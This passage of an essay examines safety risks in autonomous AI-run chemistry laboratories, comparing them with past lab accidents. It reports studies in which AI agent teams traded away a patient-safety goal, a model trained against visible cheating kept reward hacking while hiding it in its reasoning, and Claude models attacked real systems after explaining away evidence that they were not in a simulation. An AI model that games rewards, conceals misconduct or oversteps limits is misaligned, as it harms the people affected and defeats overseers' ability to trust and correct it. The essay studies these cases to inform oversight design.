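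Autonomous experiments can still go wrong because nobody thought to set a limit. Ginkgo's staff had no rule against changing the amount of buffer until GPT-5 changed it. The Toronto and Ginkgo experiments are direct evidence that supervision failures carry over, although both experiments were nearly harmless.

Language models can also reintroduce the problem with spoken limits. If someone types "use only small amounts" into a model's instructions, the model has to interpret the phrase, as the students at Texas Tech did. A program that checks every command against a 100-milligram limit removes the need for interpretation.

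### Leaving the AI to decide when to ask

The Texas Tech students did not consult their professors because they thought wetting the explosive made it safe. The decision about whether to ask was left to the people who had misunderstood the danger. An autonomous laboratory has the same problem if the AI decides when to consult a person. Conventional software that sends every request above a fixed threshold to a chemist would avoid this, at least for known dangers.

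The best evidence on AI comes by analogy from software development. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient.

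No agent could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445.

The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that did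 well on one task will do well on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The sepsis teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results much less well.

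Requiring every programmer to report safety concerns to the manager, which would decide what to do, did not close the gap on the sepsis task. A likely reason is that an agent that never tests the whole program has nothing to report. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change anyone's work was more effective. Averaged across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety document raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

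In a laboratory, one agent might choose the recipe, another schedule the robots and a third interpret the results. Each could do its own job correctly while none of them considered what happens when the chemicals mix. The comparison is limited because the researchers used only Anthropic's models and deliberately set conflicting goals. But laboratories also have conflicting goals, such as getting a result by Friday and repeating a doubtful measurement.

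An AI that decides when to ask also decides what to disclose, and training can make it disclose less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for cheating (earning a high score without doing the task properly) also covered the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before.

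A supervisor who counted admissions would have wrongly concluded that cheating was falling. Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and admitted it 89 times. If cheating rose by 26%, it would cheat 126 times at the end and admit it 80 times. Admissions would fall by about a tenth, while unadmitted cheating would more than quadruple, from 11 cases to 46.

This evidence also applies by analogy, and the run was not part of any production model. It still gives laboratories a reason not to train or select an AI for reporting few problems. Principal investigators face a similar difficulty when junior researchers do not report their injuries.

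### Many small changes with no comparison to the original

At Hawaii, the researchers had a sensible reason for every change, but nobody compared the latest set-up with the original plan. An autonomous laboratory makes this problem worse by default, because a closed-loop experiment changes something in every trial. Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 mixtures, which is direct evidence that software makes long series of unreviewed changes. There is no evidence that such a series has hurt anyone.

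Software could also have compared each of Ekins-Coward's fills with the approved limits in less than a second, but the Hawaii laboratory had no such check. Whether the check would have helped depends on which limits people had approved.

### Giving an optimiser the Hawaii task

Suppose an optimiser has to grow as many bacteria as possible from one 50-litre tank of gas. It can choose the pressure and the proportions of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and it receives a measurement of growth after each run.

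The bacteria run out of oxygen first, so an optimiser working from growth measurements would tend to add more. Those measurements don't show the danger, and ten fills without an explosion would only give it ten more results about growth. Many optimisers also start by spreading their trials across the whole permitted range, so one of the first fills could be close to the pressure limit, whereas Ekins-Coward reached her highest pressure only on the eleventh fill.

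The table applies seven possible limits to the real fills.

| Limit given to the optimiser | First fill (37.4 psi, 26.7% oxygen) | Later fills |
|---|---|---|
| Commands are valid and the equipment is free | Passes | All pass |
| Pressure up to 140 psi, the tank's rating | Passes | All pass |
| Pressure up to 50 psi, which Yu called normal | Passes | All stopped |
| Oxygen up to 20%, as in Yu's recipe | Stopped | The second passes, at 19.8% |
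| Oxygen up to 4%, the strictest limit Ekins-Coward had found | Stopped | Every analysed fill stopped |
| Heat from burning the gas up to 50 kJ, roughly what the small vessel held | Stopped | Every analysed fill stopped |
| Dry air only, as the tank's instructions required | Stopped | All stopped |

*Safe-SDL* writes a limit as a function whose value must not be positive. The pressure limit is c = P − 140, which gives −102.6 for the first fill, apparently a comfortable margin. The strict oxygen limit is c = O − 4, which gives 22.7 for the same tank of gas, far over the limit.

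The heat limit needs a short calculation. At 37.4 psi on the gauge, the tank held about 7.3 moles of gas, including nearly 2 moles of oxygen, enough to burn almost 4 moles of hydrogen and release about 0.9 megajoules. That is 20 times the heat that the gas in the small vessel could release. A limit on heat covers size, pressure and composition together, so a series of small changes cannot bypass it.

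Setting the oxygen limit at the level in the intended recipe would have been an easy mistake. That limit would have looked strict because it stopped the first fill, but it would have allowed the second, which was also explosive. The limit in the tank's instructions would have stopped all eleven fills, and the person entering it would not have needed to know anything about hydrogen.

To enforce the oxygen limit, the software has to check the requested amounts before it opens a valve. Ekins-Coward measured the composition after filling the tank, when an explosive mixture already existed. The order also matters, because if a robot put the oxygen in first and then added hydrogen, the mixture would pass through the explosive range on its way down to 4% oxygen. *Safe-SDL* allows for limits on the order of steps. It also proposes treating each operation like a change to a database, with a simulation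 and a safety test before anything moves, and a way to undo an operation that fails. Gases are hard to unmix, so safety here depends mostly on the test beforehand.

The strict limit also makes the original task impossible. With 4% oxygen, the tank would hold less than 0.9 moles of oxygen even at 140 psi, less than half the amount in the first fill, so the optimiser would keep reporting poor growth. The Texas Tech students ignored a limit that got in the way of their work. Software cannot ignore a limit that another program enforces, but a disappointed researcher can raise it, as the Toronto researcher did with the maximum number of measurements.

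Feeding the gases from separate cylinders would have solved the problem. The optimiser could not have suggested this because it could change only the pressure and the mixture, not the piping. When a campaign keeps running into a limit, a person has to ask whether the equipment needs to change.

### Warnings explained away

The Hawaii researchers treated a small explosion as an anomaly, and T2's owners carried on after three batches overheated. In both places, people had seen the process work and wanted it to continue. A simple automatic alarm removes this cause of failure because it responds to the hundredth high temperature the same way it did to the first. But people can still switch it off. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, for example, stopped using their safety sensors.

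An AI that interprets warnings may also explain them away. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

In one test, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic then edited the record of that test to make the truth more obvious and let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. Everything it did was an attempt to complete its exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two problems with the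 models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

This is evidence by analogy, and the cases differ. The models had false instructions, whereas nobody had told the Hawaii researchers that an explosion would be harmless. Anthropic had also deliberately left out the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks.

The same confusion could happen in laboratories that rehearse experiments in a digital copy before running them, because an AI that works in both places might mistake a real furnace for a simulated one. The equipment should therefore reject commands from a rehearsal without relying on the AI to tell the two apart. More generally, an AI should need agreement from someone who is not trying to finish the experiment before it continues after a warning.

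### Inspecting what is easy to inspect

The inspectors at UCLA and Hawaii checked storage and documents because they could do so in a short visit. Automatic checks similarly cover what is easy to program, such as whether a command has the right format or whether two robot arms will collide. Neither RABIT nor the Toronto checks covered what the chemicals might do.

An autonomous laboratory gives inspectors much better records. At Texas Tech, a professor would have had to find one undated line in a notebook to learn about the 10 grams, whereas software could list the largest amount of every compound made that week. But *Rise of the Robochemist* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic logs often leave out what people do around the machines, such as setting up equipment and making small adjustments. The Hawaii tank's leaking seals and missing ground connection would probably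 not have appeared in a log of commands.

A complete record is also useful only if someone searches it properly. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 records and missed the relevant set. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other incident as serious. A laboratory could similarly use simple rules to select the 2% of runs with unusual amounts, temperatures or combinations, and review those closely. This review would come after the experiments, so it cannot replace limits.

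### Who can stop a run

Safety officers at UCLA and Texas Tech hesitated to confront professors, who had more power in the university. An autonomous laboratory removes this problem because its software refuses a professor's command as readily as a student's. The Toronto software refused or deferred twelve requests without needing anyone's agreement.

But the professor usually controls the program. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking when it conflicted with Uber's own system, and a professor could likewise switch off a check that interrupts a campaign. The safety office would need to control the limits on the most dangerous work, or at least receive a message when anyone changes them. There is no evidence on whether universities with autonomous laboratories have given their safety offices that power.

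Authority is also of little use to someone who cannot see the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams in which reviewers could withhold approval until a programmer made changes. Some reviewers had explicit instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap with single agents. T2's owners also had the authority to stop production on any day in the three years before the explosion.

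Stopping the software may not stop the reaction. The A-Lab's furnaces stay hot after the robots stop, and T2's reaction would have continued even if every computer in the plant had been turned off. When a reaction heats itself, the person with authority to stop it also needs a physical means of doing so, such as backup cooling that does not depend on the main system's water supply.

### Supervisors who do not know the hazard

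T2's owners did not know about the second reaction because they had never heated the mixture far enough to find it. The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a smaller example. A tube exploded overnight in a fume hood and set fire to other material stored there. The researcher had reportedly run the reaction before with the same apparatus, but the reaction turned out to need a high-pressure reactor. The university now requires approval before anyone leaves a reaction unattended, which helps only if the approver knows when a reaction needs a high-pressure reactor.

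An autonomous laboratory would still have this problem. Optimising yield does not require software to check for a reaction just above its temperature range. The problem could be worse in a commercial laboratory that runs experiments for customers in many fields, because its staff cannot be experts in all of them. These conclusions rest on analogy with the accidents and with tests in which AI models underestimated laboratory risks more often than people did.

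AI could also help. A model that searched the literature before each campaign might have found the 1960 patent containing hints of T2's second reaction. Robots could routinely heat small samples of every new mixture before making a larger batch. Both would improve on what T2 did, but only if the laboratory required them. The chemist at T2 ran 110 trials but never tested what happened when the mixture got too hot.

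### The case that automation makes laboratories safer

The strongest argument for autonomous laboratories is that they keep the chemist away from the hazard. Sangji was holding the syringe, the Texas Tech student was stirring the explosive, and Ekins-Coward was touching the tank. If machines had done the same work behind a barrier, all three would probably have escaped injury, with or without a lab coat or goggles.

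In January 2019, pressure built up in a one-litre reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the reactor released its contents into an enclosure, according to The Tech's *Chemical reaction leads to small fire in basement of Building 66* (2019). The resulting fire stayed inside the enclosure and set off the sprinklers. It was out before the fire department arrived, and nobody was hurt. The supervisors may have made mistakes that let the pressure build up, but the enclosure still protected people.

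Machines can already do some of the work that has injured people. Zhu and colleagues describe the Schlenkputer, which automates reactions with chemicals that must not touch air, the broad class that includes the tert-butyllithium Sangji used. They also point out that an operator controlling a robot remotely can use their judgement without standing next to the hazard.

Robots may also reduce the temptation to make large batches. The Texas Tech students made 10 grams partly because they worried that several small batches would differ. A robot that makes small batches consistently would remove much of that worry. Ginkgo's robots already work at a tiny scale.

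The comparison should also be with laboratories as they are now. In the 2012 survey, many supervisors did not regularly check on safety, and few American academics reported assessing risk. A program that catches only half of all mistakes would still be an improvement for the many students who currently work with no check. It would also be available at night, and people could question the plan without causing offence.

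This case is convincing for the same experiment at the same scale. It is weaker if laboratories respond to the added distance with more dangerous work or larger quantities. An enclosure that can contain an explosion in a one-litre reactor might not contain one in a 50-litre tank of hydrogen and oxygen. At T2, the explosion killed two people in a separate control room and injured members of the public outside the plant.

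Zhu and colleagues conclude that conventional automation cannot fully eliminate the risks of dangerous chemicals, because people still have to set up, supervise and frequently assist the machines. Nobody has compared injury rates in autonomous and ordinary laboratories, so there is no direct evidence that automation reduces injuries. However, the physical argument for expecting fewer injuries at the bench is much stronger than the evidence for most safety training.

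### Nobody to hear or smell a fault

Some dangers arise, or at least matter much more, once people leave the room. At the University of Akron, researchers noticed a burning smell and opened the laboratory door to find a four-litre bottle of chemical waste on fire. Someone had thrown away a metal catalyst that was still reactive. One researcher phoned for help, another pulled the fire alarm and a third put out the fire. Software that checks a robot's commands would not have detected this fire, because no command caused it.

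Robots can also miss changes that a chemist would see immediately. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of a liquid starting to boil, a gas condensing and crystals forming. A laboratory can add a sensor for any of these changes, but only if someone anticipates the need for it. A person can smell many problems that nobody listed in advance.

A 2021 fire in a Vienna chemistry laboratory had even less to do with an experiment. In an email discussion archived with Schmidt's *Insights from a laboratory fire* (2023), the safety specialist Ralph Stuart wrote that it had apparently started in a laptop's neglected lithium battery. The laptop belonged with an old analytical instrument and had not been used for a long time. The fire gutted the laboratory and destroyed equipment, samples and notebooks.

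To prevent this fire, someone needed to notice an old computer and remove its battery. That is a task for an inspection of the whole room, and better supervision of experiments would not have helped. Autonomous laboratories have many computers attached to instruments, and some have mobile robots with much larger lithium batteries. They need ordinary smoke detectors and sprinklers that work without the AI. They should also keep their experimental records in another building so that investigators can use them after a fire.

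The laboratories in Akron, Delaware and Vienna were all conventional, so the evidence from them applies to autonomous experiments only by analogy. It also does not always favour human presence. A person who smells smoke may put out a fire or get hurt trying, and an enclosure with automatic fire suppression might do better than either a person or an empty room.

### One error repeated across many runs

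A mistake in shared software affects every run until someone finds it, whereas a student who misreads a balance spoils one batch. Ginkgo provides direct evidence of this on a small scale. Incubation times varied, but GPT-5 did not receive them at first, which could have distorted its conclusions for three rounds.

The damage from a repeated error depends on how often people check. Ginkgo ran more than 580 plates in six months, or about 22 a week. If someone reviews the laboratory every Friday, a fault introduced on Monday could affect all 22. For a hazardous process, the laboratory could run one trial after every software update and have a chemist examine it before releasing the rest. That would delay the campaign by one trial and catch the errors that appear every time.

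Two laboratories that use the same control software and the same AI could also make the same mistake in the same week, even if they never communicate. Similarly, all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company. A second AI check would help less than expected if it runs on the same model as the first.

People repeat errors too. Hurley learned his way of filling syringes from other researchers and probably passed it on to Sangji. Software has the advantage that a correction spreads as easily as a mistake. After the overfilled plate, Ginkgo's staff added one rule that applied to every later design. At Texas Tech, by contrast, some members of the research groups did not hear about the 30-gram near miss until three years later.

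### Maintenance near machines that never stop

Operators buy autonomous laboratories partly because they can run all night, which leaves fewer natural breaks for maintenance. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 216 Fire in processing plant laboratory* describes a fire in a fume cupboard that staff had used so continuously that nobody could carry out the scheduled maintenance on its chemical-resistant surface. The fire-retarding coating on the back panel wore away, and the plastic underneath deteriorated and caught fire while samples were dissolving in acid. The fire destroyed the laboratory, but nobody was hurt.

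The equipment in that laboratory was conventional, so the evidence is by analogy, but the cause applies directly to a robot that works 24 hours a day. An optimiser that scores higher for running more experiments will favour them over maintenance breaks unless its limits require the breaks. The simplest solution is to block new trials after a fixed number of runs or hours until a person has inspected the equipment.

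Someone has to return to the bench for that inspection, as happens when tasks fail at the A-Lab. That person may have to reach into places where a robot normally moves, and some systems, such as RABIT, cannot detect people. A separate interlock should cut power to the robot whenever someone opens the enclosure. People again need protective equipment during repairs and cleaning, so the lapses seen at UCLA could recur.

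Maintenance workers also need to know what the software has made. The technician who repaired the Hawaii tank did not know what it would hold. In an autonomous laboratory, the contents of a vessel may have changed several times since a person last handled it. The control software already records what goes into each vessel, so it could show the current contents on a label or screen beside the equipment. Without that display, a repair technician could know less about the chemicals than anyone who worked at the bench in the four accidents.
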